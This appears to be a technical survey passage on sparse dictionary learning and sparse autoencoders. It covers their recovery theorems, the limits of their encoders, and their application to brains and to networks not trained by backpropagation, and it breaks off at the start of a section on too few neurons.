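# Sparse dictionary learning applied to brains, spiking networks and other systems not trained by backpropagation

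## What sparse dictionary learning is, and which systems are not trained by gradient descent

Sparse dictionary learning describes complicated signals as sums of a few simple parts. It takes a large collection of vectors, such as the firing rates of a thousand neurons at each of a million moments, and finds a list of directions such that every vector lies close to a weighted sum of a few of them. The list is the dictionary, and each direction is an atom. The method began in the 1990s as a model of how the visual cortex encodes images. Since 2023 AI researchers have used it to study the internal activity of language models, which learn by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts every connection in the direction that reduces the model's error. Researchers have also applied it to recordings of brain activity, networks whose units communicate in spikes, networks shaped by evolution,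 and untrained networks with random connections, but it is much less clear what the atoms mean in these systems.

### The model and two ways of fitting it

Write x for the activity of a system at one moment: a column of numbers, one per neuron. The method assumes that

x ≈ Dz

where D is the dictionary, a table whose columns are the atoms, and z is the code, a column with one number per atom, nearly all of them zero. If the only non-zero entries of z are a 3 in place 12 and a 0.5 in place 407, then x is roughly three times atom 12 plus half of atom 407. Fitting the model means choosing D, and a z for every recorded x, so as to make the following as small as possible on average:

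‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes every active atom by adding up the absolute values of the entries of z, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error. Each atom also has to keep a fixed length. Otherwise the fit could reduce the penalty just by making the atoms very long and the entries of z very small.

When a dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more atoms than neurons, the equation x = Dz has infinitely many solutions, and only the sparsity requirement selects one. Mathematicians have worked out in some detail the conditions under which it selects the right one. Each atom is a guess at a feature, which is a property of the input or the task that the learner represents. The learner is the system under study together with the process that shaped it.

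Sparse coding, the original form of the method, solves a fresh optimisation problem for every x. In the notation of Lian and Burkitt (2025), in *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization*, adapted slightly, the code moves according to

change in z ∝ Dᵀ(x − Dz) − λQ′(z)

where Q is the sparsity penalty and Q′ its slope. The bracket holds whatever part of the activity the current code fails to explain. Each entry of z grows to the extent that its atom matches this remainder, while the penalty pulls it back towards zero. Overlapping atoms therefore compete: once one of them has accounted for a piece of the activity, that piece is gone from the remainder and the others have less to match. When z has stopped moving, the dictionary takes a small step of its own, in proportion to (x − Dz)zᵀ, and the procedure goes on to the next x.

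A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does the same job with a small network made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero, which gives z. The decoder rebuilds the activity by computing Dz plus another constant. Training adjusts both parts together to reduce the same sum of error and penalty. After training, computing z for a new x takes one matrix multiplication, whereas sparse coding has to solve an optimisation problem for each x.

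An encoder of this kind is fast, but it cannot return the best code for every input if features outnumber neurons and two or more can be active together, even where sparse coding could. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved this in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. Before the zeroing step, the encoder's outputs are a linear transformation of x, so they span no more dimensions than there are neurons, and zeroing the negatives cannot fix that. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) suggests that this shortfall might explain why SAEs do not always find the same features in different models. O'Neill and colleagues also tested a compromise that keeps the SAE's dictionary but discards its encoder and optimises the code for each input instead.

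Sparse coding is not necessarily better than a sparse autoencoder (SAE), even where it is practical. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) worried that a powerful optimiser might extract features that the network itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder closely resembles a layer of a language model, so it should recover roughly the features that the next layer could. This argument is sensible for language models but weaker for a brain, or for any learner that does not process its own activity through a matrix and a threshold.

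### From visual cortex to language models

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field tried to explain simple cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex that each respond to an edge of a particular orientation and scale in one small part of the visual field. Earlier attempts had used principal components analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, but this produced patterns smeared across the whole image. Olshausen and Field looked for a sparse code instead. They fitted a dictionary of 192 atoms to patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest, over about 400,000 presentations. The vast majority of the atoms became small, oriented, edge-like patterns resembling the receptive fields of simple cells. The algorithm also recovered the parts of artificial images built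 from known parts. A sequel, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), gave particular attention to overcomplete codes.

For Olshausen and Field, x was a picture and the entries of z stood for neurons, whereas in later work on the inside of networks, x is the activity of the neurons and the entries of z stand for features. Their 1996 success therefore does not show that a dictionary fitted to recordings from visual cortex would find anything new there. If the neurons already form a sparse code, each dictionary element would probably just match a single neuron.

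Researchers look for directions other than single neurons because single neurons are often hard to interpret. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition deliberately by training a tiny network to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposed pairs. At 90%, it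 kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Features with overlapping directions can interfere, but this happens less often when each is rarely present, because they seldom occur together.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that perpendicular feature directions also produce polysemantic neurons if they are rotated away from the neurons' axes. Bricken and colleagues give a simpler case, in which a single on-off neuron helps predict which of four mutually exclusive things comes next. Firing for two of them gives a lower cross-entropy (about 0.7 nats) than firing for one (about 0.8), so training favours a polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Finding mixed selectivity in a neural recording is therefore not enough to show superposition.

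Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic brought the method to wide attention in AI. They recorded just over 8 billion activation vectors from a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 atoms on them. They examined one dictionary of 4,096 atoms closely and argued that its typical atom, unlike the typical neuron, had an interpretable meaning. They took no position on whether the model is made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

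### Learners of other kinds

Almost every large AI system gets its gradient from backpropagation, which works out how each connection affects the error by passing error signals backward through the network. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) classified 32 representative pairings of an architecture with a learning rule. Sixteen used global gradients of this kind, seven used approximate or indirect ones, and the rest differed widely from one another. They warn that these counts describe only their own selection, not how common each kind is.

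An untrained network still has its initial random connections. Some working systems are mostly untrained. An echo state network, for example, keeps a random recurrent core fixed and trains only the final readout. The readout does not affect the core's dynamics, so a dictionary fitted to the core's activity describes an untrained network, even if the whole system performs well.

An evolution strategy trains networks by making random changes to a population of them and favouring the ones that perform better. According to *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), early implementations stayed at around a million parameters, and only recent work has scaled the approach to language models. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), researchers used it to pretrain a small six-layer recurrent language model whose weights are all 8-bit integers. Such a model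 is hard to train with backpropagation, but an evolution strategy needs only a score for how well the model performs.

Other networks use local learning rules, which change a connection using only signals available at that connection. The classic example is Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between two units that are active together. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a refinement of this rule, the change depends on which unit fired first and how long before the other. Some variants add a third signal, such as a reward, which the network broadcasts to many connections at once.

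In an energy-based network, activity moves downhill on an energy function until it settles, and the settled state is the network's response to the input. In a predictive-coding network the energy is the sum of squared prediction errors between neighbouring layers. Each layer predicts the one below it in the original neuroscience models, but in some recent versions the predictions run from the input upward. One way to train energy-based networks is equilibrium propagation. The network first settles freely, then settles again while a weak force pulls its output towards the correct answer. Each connection changes according to the difference between the two states. As the force gets weaker, this change approaches the one that gradient descent would make, so the network can descend a gradient without a separate backward pass. *Equilibrium Propagation and Hamiltonian Inference in the Diffusive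 Fitzhugh-Nagumo Model* (2026) stresses that these updates are fully local. They can also be effective at scale. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) trained a ten-layer network on a standard collection of labelled photographs and got a top-5 error of 13.23%, against 12.2% with backpropagation. Top-5 error is the share of images for which the right label is not among the network's five best guesses.

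Brains are the hardest to place because nobody knows their learning rule. A team under Mark Harnett at MIT has narrowed the possibilities somewhat. The researchers let mice earn a sugary reward by controlling eight to ten of their own neurons, some of which had to become more active and others less. According to the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, the two groups of neurons received opposite signals at their dendrites, the branches that take in signals, and the mice failed to learn when the team suppressed those signals. Backpropagation also relies on teaching signals specific to individual neurons, but so would many other rules, and the study's preprint, *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, still describes the brain's solution as unknown.

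"Not trained by gradient descent" is a loose label. Energy-based networks are given this label, although they descend one gradient when they settle and another when they learn. Many evolution strategies average their random changes, weighted by score, which estimates the gradient of a smoothed version of the score. *Frozen algorithms* makes a more general argument for neural circuits. At any moment, the gradient is the direction of connection changes to which performance is most sensitive, so a learner that improves by small steps has to move at least partly in that direction, whatever its rule. Most of these learners differ from a language model in that they don't use backpropagation, which is a narrower difference than not following a gradient.

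"Spiking" describes how a network's units signal, not how the network learns, so spiking networks are not a separate category here. A typical spiking unit adds up its input over time, emits a brief pulse when the total crosses a threshold, and resets. The jump at the threshold has no slope that backpropagation can use, so engineers substitute a smooth curve during training, a method called a surrogate gradient. They can also train the same network with spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Al Mubasher and Awad therefore list the two versions under different headings. We can learn little about learning rules from a result on "spiking networks" unless we know which training method the researchers used.

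The dictionary has its own training procedure, which can be confused with that of the system under study. Bricken and colleagues fitted their dictionary with Adam, a standard gradient-descent optimiser, and researchers usually do something similar even when the system under study was not trained by gradient descent. Olshausen and Field also updated their atoms by gradient descent, but Lian and Burkitt show that this update is Hebbian, and that sparse coding is identical to a two-layer predictive-coding network under some settings. Sparse coding would therefore itself count as a system not trained by backpropagation. Fitting a dictionary does not affect the system under study, because the fit treats the recorded vectors as fixed data and passes no signal back to whatever produced them, so researchers can fit an SAE to recordings from a mouse without any theory of how mice learn.

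That independence makes the method easy to apply but its results hard to interpret, because it will return a dictionary for any collection of vectors, including pure noise. Using the equation x ≈ Dz means assuming that each feature has a fixed direction, that features present together add up, and that few are present at once. It also means assuming that a single vector captures the learner's state, which may not be true for a network that takes time to settle or that signals in pulses. What must a learner be like for these assumptions to hold, and for the atoms to be its features?

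## When a dictionary can be recovered from activity alone

The theorems on when sparse dictionary learning recovers the correct dictionary concern only the activity vectors. If the activity is a sum of a few fixed directions, and the directions and their combinations meet certain requirements, the method can in principle recover the directions from a mouse's cortex as well as from a language model. However, nobody can check all of these conditions on a recording.

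Below, d is the number of neurons, n the number of atoms, and k the largest number of atoms active at once.

### With a known dictionary

Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, deals with the easier half of the problem: finding the code z behind an activity vector x when the dictionary D is already known. If two different codes, each with at most k active atoms, gave the same x, nobody could tell from x which had occurred. Subtracting one code from the other would leave a combination of at most 2k atoms that cancels to zero. Sparse codes are therefore unique exactly when no group of 2k or fewer atoms can cancel, which Hillar and Sommer (2011) call the spark condition in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*

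Atoms that overlap only slightly cannot cancel unless many of them take part. Give every atom length one, and let the coherence μ be the largest overlap between any two of them, measured as the absolute value of their inner product. In a group of s atoms that cancels, pick the atom with the largest coefficient. The other s − 1 atoms have to cancel it, and each can supply at most a fraction μ of what that takes, so s − 1 must be at least 1/μ. It follows that a code is unique whenever 2k is below 1 + 1/μ, or

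k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

Searching through every possible set of active atoms would take far too long. Two practical alternatives are orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks atoms one at a time, and basis pursuit, which minimises the sum of the absolute values in the code. *Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) gives a sufficient condition for both methods to succeed, and the bound above implies that condition.

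The coherence condition is easy to check but very pessimistic. Atoms in an overcomplete dictionary must overlap, and their coherence is at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))), a classical limit used in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026). For 768 neurons and 4,096 atoms this limit is about 0.033, so the condition guarantees recovery only up to k = 15, even for the best possible dictionary of that size. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) fitted dictionaries of this size to a language model with k = 40.

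A condition on groups of atoms gives better guarantees than one on pairs. The restricted isometry property requires every small group of atoms to be nearly perpendicular as a group, so that ‖Dz‖² stays close to ‖z‖² for every sparse z. Suitable random directions have this property with high probability once d exceeds some constant times k log(n/k). The logarithm appears because there are roughly (n/k)ᵏ ways to choose the active atoms, so the activity must carry information proportional to k log(n/k) to identify them. With 4,096 atoms and k = 40, the expression is about 185 before multiplying by the constant, compared with 768 neurons. For a fixed k, the number of recoverable features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. This is only a reason for optimism about superposition, because a learner's feature directions need not resemble random ones.

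### Three atoms in a plane

The smallest overcomplete example has two neurons and three atoms of length one, spaced at 120 degrees:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), a₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

If a dictionary has three unit-length atoms, a₁, a₂ and a₃, spaced 120° apart in a plane, any two of them have an inner product of −1/2. The coherence μ, which is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms, is therefore 1/2. A code with k active atoms is guaranteed to be the unique sparsest code if k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, which here is 1.5, so the guarantee covers only codes with one active atom. For example, if the activity is 2a₁, the only code with a single active atom is the correct one, which gives a₁ a coefficient of 2.

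Now let a₁ and a₂ be active together, each with strength 1. Their sum is (1/2, √3/2), which equals −a₃. A code that allows negative entries can represent this activity with one atom, a₃ with coefficient −1, while the true code uses two. The false code also has the smaller sum of absolute values (1 against 2), so a sparse coding algorithm will select the wrong atom and still reconstruct the activity perfectly.

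Restricting the code to non-negative values correctly identifies both active atoms. Because the three atoms add up to zero, every code that fits this activity has the form (1 + t, 1 + t, t). The false code has t = −1, which the restriction rules out. Of the codes that remain, the sparsest is the true one, with t = 0. Ivanitskiy and colleagues treat the three atoms as red, green and blue and note that non-negative mixtures of at most two colours always have a unique representation. Mixtures of all three do not. For example, a dark red and a medium salmon produce the same activity. Equal amounts of all three produce no activity, and Shi and colleagues observe that no decoder could distinguish this case from one in which all three are absent.

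The non-negativity constraint that helped in this example applied to the strengths of the features, not to the neurons' firing rates. Firing rates can never fall below zero, but a feature could still push some neurons below their baseline, and a feature such as the direction of movement along an axis might naturally take both signs. Requiring the atoms themselves to have no negative entries makes the two-neuron case worse, because all three atoms then lie in the same quarter of the plane, where the middle one is always a positive mixture of the outer two. A non-negative code is a sensible choice for a learner whose features are either absent or present to some degree, but we cannot tell whether a brain is such a learner from the sign of its firing rates.

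### With an unknown dictionary

In practice D is unknown, so we have to infer the atoms and codes together. We can always reorder the atoms, or lengthen an atom and shrink its coefficients to match, without changing the reconstruction. Identifiability therefore means recovering the dictionary up to the order and scale of its atoms.

A dictionary can be recovered from activity alone because sparse data lie on a limited set of flat surfaces. Suppose at most two atoms are active at once. Samples in which atoms 1 and 2 are active lie in one plane, samples with atoms 1 and 3 lie in another, and the two planes meet along a line, which is the direction of atom 1. With enough samples to determine the planes, we can find the atoms from their intersections. Hillar and Sommer proved that if D satisfies the spark condition and the data contain k + 1 randomly drawn samples for every possible set of k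 active atoms, then with probability one, every k-sparse description of the data with the same number of atoms matches the original up to reordering and rescaling. Any algorithm that reconstructs the data with k-sparse codes and that number of atoms has therefore found the original atoms.

The three atoms in the plane fail this test even with non-negative codes. If all three are rotated by the same angle, they still divide the plane into three wedges, so every activity vector is still a non-negative mixture of two of them. If two atoms are active in most samples, the data provide little evidence for the true dictionary over a rotated one. The true directions stand out only when many samples contain a single active atom, because those samples fall along three lines. The dictionary may therefore be hard to recover even when the code would be easy to recover from a known dictionary.

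The theorems also require enormous amounts of data. Taking k + 1 samples for every possible choice of 40 atoms from 4,096 would require about 10⁹⁸ vectors, while Bricken and colleagues had about eight billion. Hillar and Sommer's figures are sufficient rather than necessary, and they cite computer experiments in which far less data was enough. Still, for a dictionary of realistic size, the theorem shows that unlimited data would determine the dictionary, but leaves open whether a recording of realistic length would. Brain recordings are shorter and cover fewer neurons, which makes the problem worse.

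Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, relaxed several of these requirements. They allowed noise and showed that the error in the recovered atoms grows in proportion to it. They also showed that the data need not contain every combination of atoms. Roughly, it is enough that each atom appears in the same number of combinations and that the combinations containing a given atom share no other atom. For example, if 100 atoms are arranged in a ten-by-ten grid and the atoms in each row or column can be active together, these 20 groups are enough, out of about 17 trillion possible groups of ten. The proof still requires a very large number of samples from each group. If two features always occur together in fixed proportion, no analysis of the activity can separate them.

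Restricting which atoms occur together can make a dictionary recoverable even when it violates the spark condition. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with five perpendicular atoms and a sixth equal to the sum of atoms 1, 3 and 5. The sum of atoms 1 and 3 then equals atom 6 minus atom 5, so the same signal can come from two different pairs. But if the six atoms are arranged in a ring in numerical order and only neighbours are ever active together, atoms 1 and 3 never occur as a pair, and the data still determine the dictionary.

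In their theorem, guessing too large a dictionary does limited damage. Someone who fits 110 atoms instead of 100 in the grid example is still sure to recover at least 90 of the originals. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) goes further by treating the number of features as unknown and identifying the smallest set that accounts for the data, even when there are more features than dimensions. The results for SAEs are less encouraging. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) models independent features that are each absent with the same probability. According to Shi and colleagues' survey, the best-fitting SAE recovers the true features in the cases analysed only if those features are extremely sparse.

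Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which researchers compressed patches of natural images with a random matrix, halving the number of dimensions, and fitted a dictionary to the result. The atoms looked like noise, but the codes were correct. When the researchers correlated the codes with the original patches, the familiar edge-like patterns reappeared. A dictionary fitted to recordings from electrodes that each pick up many cells could likewise have meaningless-looking atoms and meaningful codes, so it is better to judge an atom by when it is active than by how it looks.

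### What a one-pass encoder adds and loses

All of these results assume a method that finds the sparsest code. An SAE's encoder does not search for that code and can get it wrong, as the three-atom example shows. Suppose the encoder computes the overlap of x with each atom and sets negative overlaps to zero. For 2a₁ the overlaps are 2, −1 and −1, which gives the correct code. For a₁ + a₂ they are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, which gives the right atoms at half their true strength. Doubling the encoder's output would correct this code but make the code for 2a₁ wrong. For a₁ + 0.4a₂ the overlaps are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, so the code omits the weaker atom.

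This is a small instance of the amortisation gap, a shortfall that O'Neill and colleagues named and proved exists. Their theorem is about exact recovery of every possible sparse code, and they acknowledge that an encoder can fall short of that standard and still do well on typical inputs.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues study a case where each feature is either on or off and the encoder only has to identify which ones are active. With d neurons, n features and well-spread atoms, a one-pass encoder succeeds with high probability on a random active set of up to about d/log n features. If it must succeed on every possible set, it can handle only about √d. The limits differ because each active feature disturbs the readout of the others by about 1/√d, and these disturbances partly cancel when they are random but all add in the same direction in the worst case. For 768 neurons and 4,096 features, the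 limits are roughly 92 and 28, leaving out constants that could change both considerably. Real features differ in strength and tend to occur in related groups, so neither number applies directly to a recording.

O'Neill and colleagues also compared encoders in practice. On artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three active at a time, the codes from sparse coding correlated with the true ones over 10% better than those from the other methods. They then trained three systems on activity from the ninth layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, using 406 million tokens of web text and dictionaries of 16,896 atoms. One was an ordinary SAE, one had an extra hidden layer in its encoder, and one used the locally competitive algorithm, a form of sparse coding in which overlapping atoms inhibit one another until the code settles.

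The interpretability test used a sample of 500 features from each method. The language model GPT-4o wrote a short description of each feature from the text that activated it most, and a second copy used the description to predict which new examples would activate the feature. The F1 score for these predictions combines the share of predicted activations that were correct with the share of activating examples the second copy identified. A perfect score is 1.

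| Encoder | Reconstruction error (normalised) | Average active atoms | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 36 | about 0.6 |
| Deeper encoder | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Locally competitive algorithm | 0.070 | 19, ignoring tiny values | about 0.6 |

The result for the locally competitive algorithm is weak evidence against sparse coding, because O'Neill and colleagues had not tuned it for data on this scale and think poor training probably explains its score. The deeper encoder's result is more informative because its features were easier to describe, which is some evidence against Bricken and colleagues' worry about powerful optimisers. However, a feature can be easy to describe even if the network doesn't use it.

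### What each encoder takes for granted

SAEs differ mainly in how they set most of the code to zero. A ReLU encoder zeroes negative values, a JumpReLU encoder zeroes values below a learned threshold, and a TopK encoder keeps only the k largest values. For each encoder, *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives the shape of the region in which an atom can be active, which determines what a feature must look like for a single atom to capture it.

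A ReLU or JumpReLU atom is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a feature only if a flat boundary separates the activity that contains the feature from the activity that does not. This fails if, for example, the same direction means different things at different magnitudes. TopK atoms compete, which makes the regions where they are active more flexible and lets them separate features that differ in angle. But TopK uses the same number of atoms for every input, so it suits features that all occupy the same number of dimensions. Features in language models seem to differ in how many dimensions they need. The days of the week lie on a circle, which needs two, while other features need only one.

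Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data and on activity from real models, and found that SAEs systematically missed features that broke their assumptions. They also built an encoder called SpaDE, which allows for both complications and found features the others had missed. So when an SAE fails to find a feature in an unfamiliar learner, the feature may be absent, or it may have a shape that the encoder cannot isolate.

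The SAE also makes an assumption about time. Its training objective sums a separate error and penalty for each moment, so shuffling the recording would leave it unchanged. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show in *Priors in Time* that this amounts statistically to assuming that the codes at successive moments are independent and equally sparse on average. They measured the activity of two language models and found that neither assumption held. The number of dimensions the activity occupied grew steadily as a text went on, and the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance at a given position.

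Ignoring the order of the samples only wastes information if the data are rich enough and the fit is good enough, because the uniqueness theorems do not depend on that order. It does harm when the SAE has too few active atoms. Lubana and colleagues prove that if the activity locally varies in at least as many dimensions as the code has active atoms, an accurate SAE must switch between different sets of atoms even for neighbouring points. A smooth change in the activity then appears as a series of jumps from one "feature" to another. Brain activity also changes smoothly much of the time, and an hour of it contains far fewer independent samples than time points. Lubana and colleagues address the problem by splitting the activity at each moment into a part that the past predicts and a sparse remainder, and treating only the remainder as independent over time.

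### Which conditions we can check

Calculating coherence takes one calculation per pair of atoms, but deciding whether a dictionary satisfies the spark condition is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. The restricted isometry property has a similar problem because it covers every possible group of k atoms. Nelson and colleagues therefore propose checking it only on combinations that appear in the fitted codes. They prove that two SAEs with low reconstruction error will have nearly the same atoms and codes if their dictionaries pass this approximate test and the combinations of active atoms are varied enough. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem offers a similar certificate. If a fitted dictionary and its codes meet the theorem's assumptions, no equally sparse alternative of the same size fits the data, apart from small differences due to noise.

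An easier test is to fit the dictionary again from a different random start. If the two fits disagree, at least one is wrong. The test should compare the codes as well as the atoms, because Nelson and colleagues prove that a perfectly stable dictionary can still leave the codes undetermined. They fitted dictionaries repeatedly to activity from Pythia-160M, a small language model, and to artificial data with known features, then compared the fits. In the table, similarity of atoms is the average cosine between matched atoms, and overlap is the share of atoms active in either fit that are active in both.

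| SAE | Similarity of atoms, Pythia | Overlap of active atoms, Pythia | Overlap of active atoms, artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Allowing negative values | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Also penalising near-cancelling groups of atoms | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Also using a five-step encoder | 0.80 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The artificial features had both positive and negative values, which helps explain why a code restricted to positive values did so badly on them. The encoder in the last row, which refines its code over several steps, solved the artificial problem almost perfectly, but on the language model it was the least stable of the four, despite having the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in training. Another possibility is that the language model's activity, unlike the artificial data, is not an exact sparse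 sum of fixed directions.

No calculation on the activity can fully settle whether the sparse model is true of a learner. A large reconstruction error counts against the model, but an SAE can reach a small error even when the model is wrong, by approximating a smoothly curved surface with many small flat patches. Nelson and colleagues point out that under their conditions these patches are identifiable. A dictionary could then reconstruct the activity well, pass the approximate isometry test and come out the same on every fit, even though its dozens of atoms correspond to a single continuous variable in the learner. Whether a learner represents its features as fixed directions depends on its task and how it learned. A theorem addresses this for trained classifiers, but the mathematics of sparse recovery assumes that the learner does.

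## What a learner must do to produce linear, sparse features

A learner's features could settle into fixed directions because of its task, its learning procedure, a shortage of neurons, or pressure to limit neural activity. None of these causes depends on backpropagation, so sparse dictionary learning need not be limited to networks trained that way. Each cause does have conditions, though, that a particular learner may fail to meet.

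### The objective

*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim that a network trained to classify its inputs represents the hidden variables behind those inputs linearly. If the variables are sparse, compressed sensing gives conditions under which sparse coding can recover them from the network's activity. Nobody knows the true variables in a real network, so the last step is to measure how easily people can interpret the atoms, assuming that a true feature is easier to interpret than a mixture.

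The claim about classifiers rests on a theorem by Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*. In their model, each input x, such as an image, is generated from a point z on a sphere, whose d coordinates are the hidden variables. Each class c has a centre v_c on the sphere, and its members have a density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), where κ sets how tightly they cluster around the centre. A function g turns z into x, and different z always give different x. The learner has a continuous encoder f, which turns x into d numbers, and a linear classifier with one vector w_c per class. The theorem is that if the learner reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy, a standard measure of how poorly predicted probabilities fit the labels, then f(x) is a linear function of z.

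The core of the argument is short. At the lowest possible cross-entropy, the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so the log-odds between any two classes a and b must also match. If the classes are equally common, this means

β (w_a − w_b)·f(x) = κ (v_a − v_b)·z

where β is a scale that the learner adjusts. With enough classes, spread widely enough over the sphere, these equations determine f(x) completely and make it linear in z, however convoluted g is.

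This argument does not depend on how the learner reached the optimum, so evolution or equilibrium propagation would produce the same linear activity if it got there. Replacing the cross-entropy loss could disturb linear features more than replacing backpropagation, because a linear readout that minimises squared error outputs probabilities instead of log-odds. Probabilities level off near 0 and 1, so the activity feeding such a readout would have to be a curved function of z.

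Real learners only approach the optimum. Reizinger and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data with 100 classes and measured how much of the variance in z a linear map could recover from the networks' activity. The map recovered 99.8% with five hidden variables, 97.2% with ten and 82.1% with twenty. With five variables and clusters five times tighter, it recovered only 65.5%. One possible reason is that tight clusters hardly overlap, so most true probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and learning them exactly barely lowers the loss. A learner can then classify well without representing z linearly.

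The theorem's assumptions also don't quite match those of the sparse recovery that is supposed to follow it. The theorem assumes as many neurons as hidden variables, so superposition isn't needed. It also places z on a sphere, where a typical point has no zero coordinates, so z is not sparse. *From superposition to sparse codes*, the 2025 version of Klindt and colleagues' argument, acknowledges both mismatches. The theorem recovers z only up to a linear transformation, which can mix all the variables together, so sparsity is needed to identify the individual atoms.

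The 2025 version also tests whether features add. The researchers added a vision model's activity for a picture of an elephant to its activity for a picture of a pink ball, then compared the sum with its activity for a picture of both. Across ten such examples, the sum matched the activity for the combined picture significantly better than the activity for the separate pictures did, whereas adding the raw pixels gave no such advantage. Ten examples are few, and addition alone is not enough, because it does not preserve which property belongs to which object. A blue triangle with a red square gives the same sum as a blue square with a red triangle. A learner that has to tell these scenes apart needs extra features for combinations such as "blue triangle", or a representation that is not a simple sum.

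### The optimiser

The procedure by which language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of one) may contribute to their linear features. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) models text as a set of on-off concepts. A context such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines some concepts, including royalty, and leaves others open, including gender. The next token, "king" or "queen", determines the rest. The model gives each context a vector f and each token a vector g, and the probability of a token is proportional to exp(f·g). Gender is linear if the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is parallel to the difference between those for "man" and "woman".

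Part of their explanation does not depend on an optimiser. Suppose the log-odds between the male and female versions of a token are the same in every context that leaves gender open, as they are when the concepts are independent. The model's log-odds are the inner product of the context vector f with the difference between the two token vectors. Every gender pair's difference vector therefore has the same inner product with every such f, so these difference vectors have the same projection onto the space spanned by those context vectors.

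Gradient descent matters for the contexts that do settle gender, where one token in each pair has probability zero. The model can only approach zero by letting the product of f and the difference grow without limit, and many directions would allow this. Jiang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of the problem, gradient descent turns all the differences for a concept towards one shared direction, the one that separates the two kinds of context by the widest margin. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97, and the Adam optimiser gave a similar pattern.

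These proofs concern gradient descent, not backpropagation, because the procedure adjusts the vectors directly, without layers to send errors back through. In the simplified problem, gradient descent performs the same task for each pair of tokens, but from a different random start. It keeps lengthening the difference between each pair's vectors until the random start no longer matters, so the differences become parallel. A learning rule that stopped once its predictions were good enough would leave some of that randomness. This could happen in an evolved network if further improvements no longer affected which networks survived.

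All of this theory describes a network's last layer before the linear readout. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that experiments usually find the clearest linear features in the middle layers, and that nobody has explained why. The theory therefore gives only indirect support for fitting dictionaries to those layers, and even less for fitting them to a brain area whose readout is unknown.

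Learning can also mix features by accident. Lecomte and colleagues show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough for every feature to have its own. By chance, one neuron may start as the best match for two unrelated features, and training then strengthens both connections. If every neuron is equally likely to be the best match, 256 features in a layer of 4,096 neurons would start with about eight such pairs. Hebbian learning should produce similar accidents, since it also strengthens connections that start with a slight advantage. If two features are represented only by the same neuron and push its activity in the same direction, no dictionary can separate them.

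Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, argue that neurons are polysemantic because each one helps compute several features. In their view, each feature has a code, a set of neurons that all compute it. For example, to detect that inputs 3 and 6 are both on, a network can connect both inputs to neurons 4 and 10. Each of these neurons computes x₃ + x₆ − 1 and sets negative results to zero, so it responds only when both inputs are on. Codes for different features share some neurons, but interference stays small as long as the codes do not overlap much. Adler and colleagues observed such codes forming gradually during gradient descent in small networks. Earlier work had constructed them by hand and proved that they compute correctly, so a network can have them without training.

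As the logical formulas in these experiments became more complex, the network could no longer fit codes with little overlap, and it stopped being accurate.

### Too few neurons

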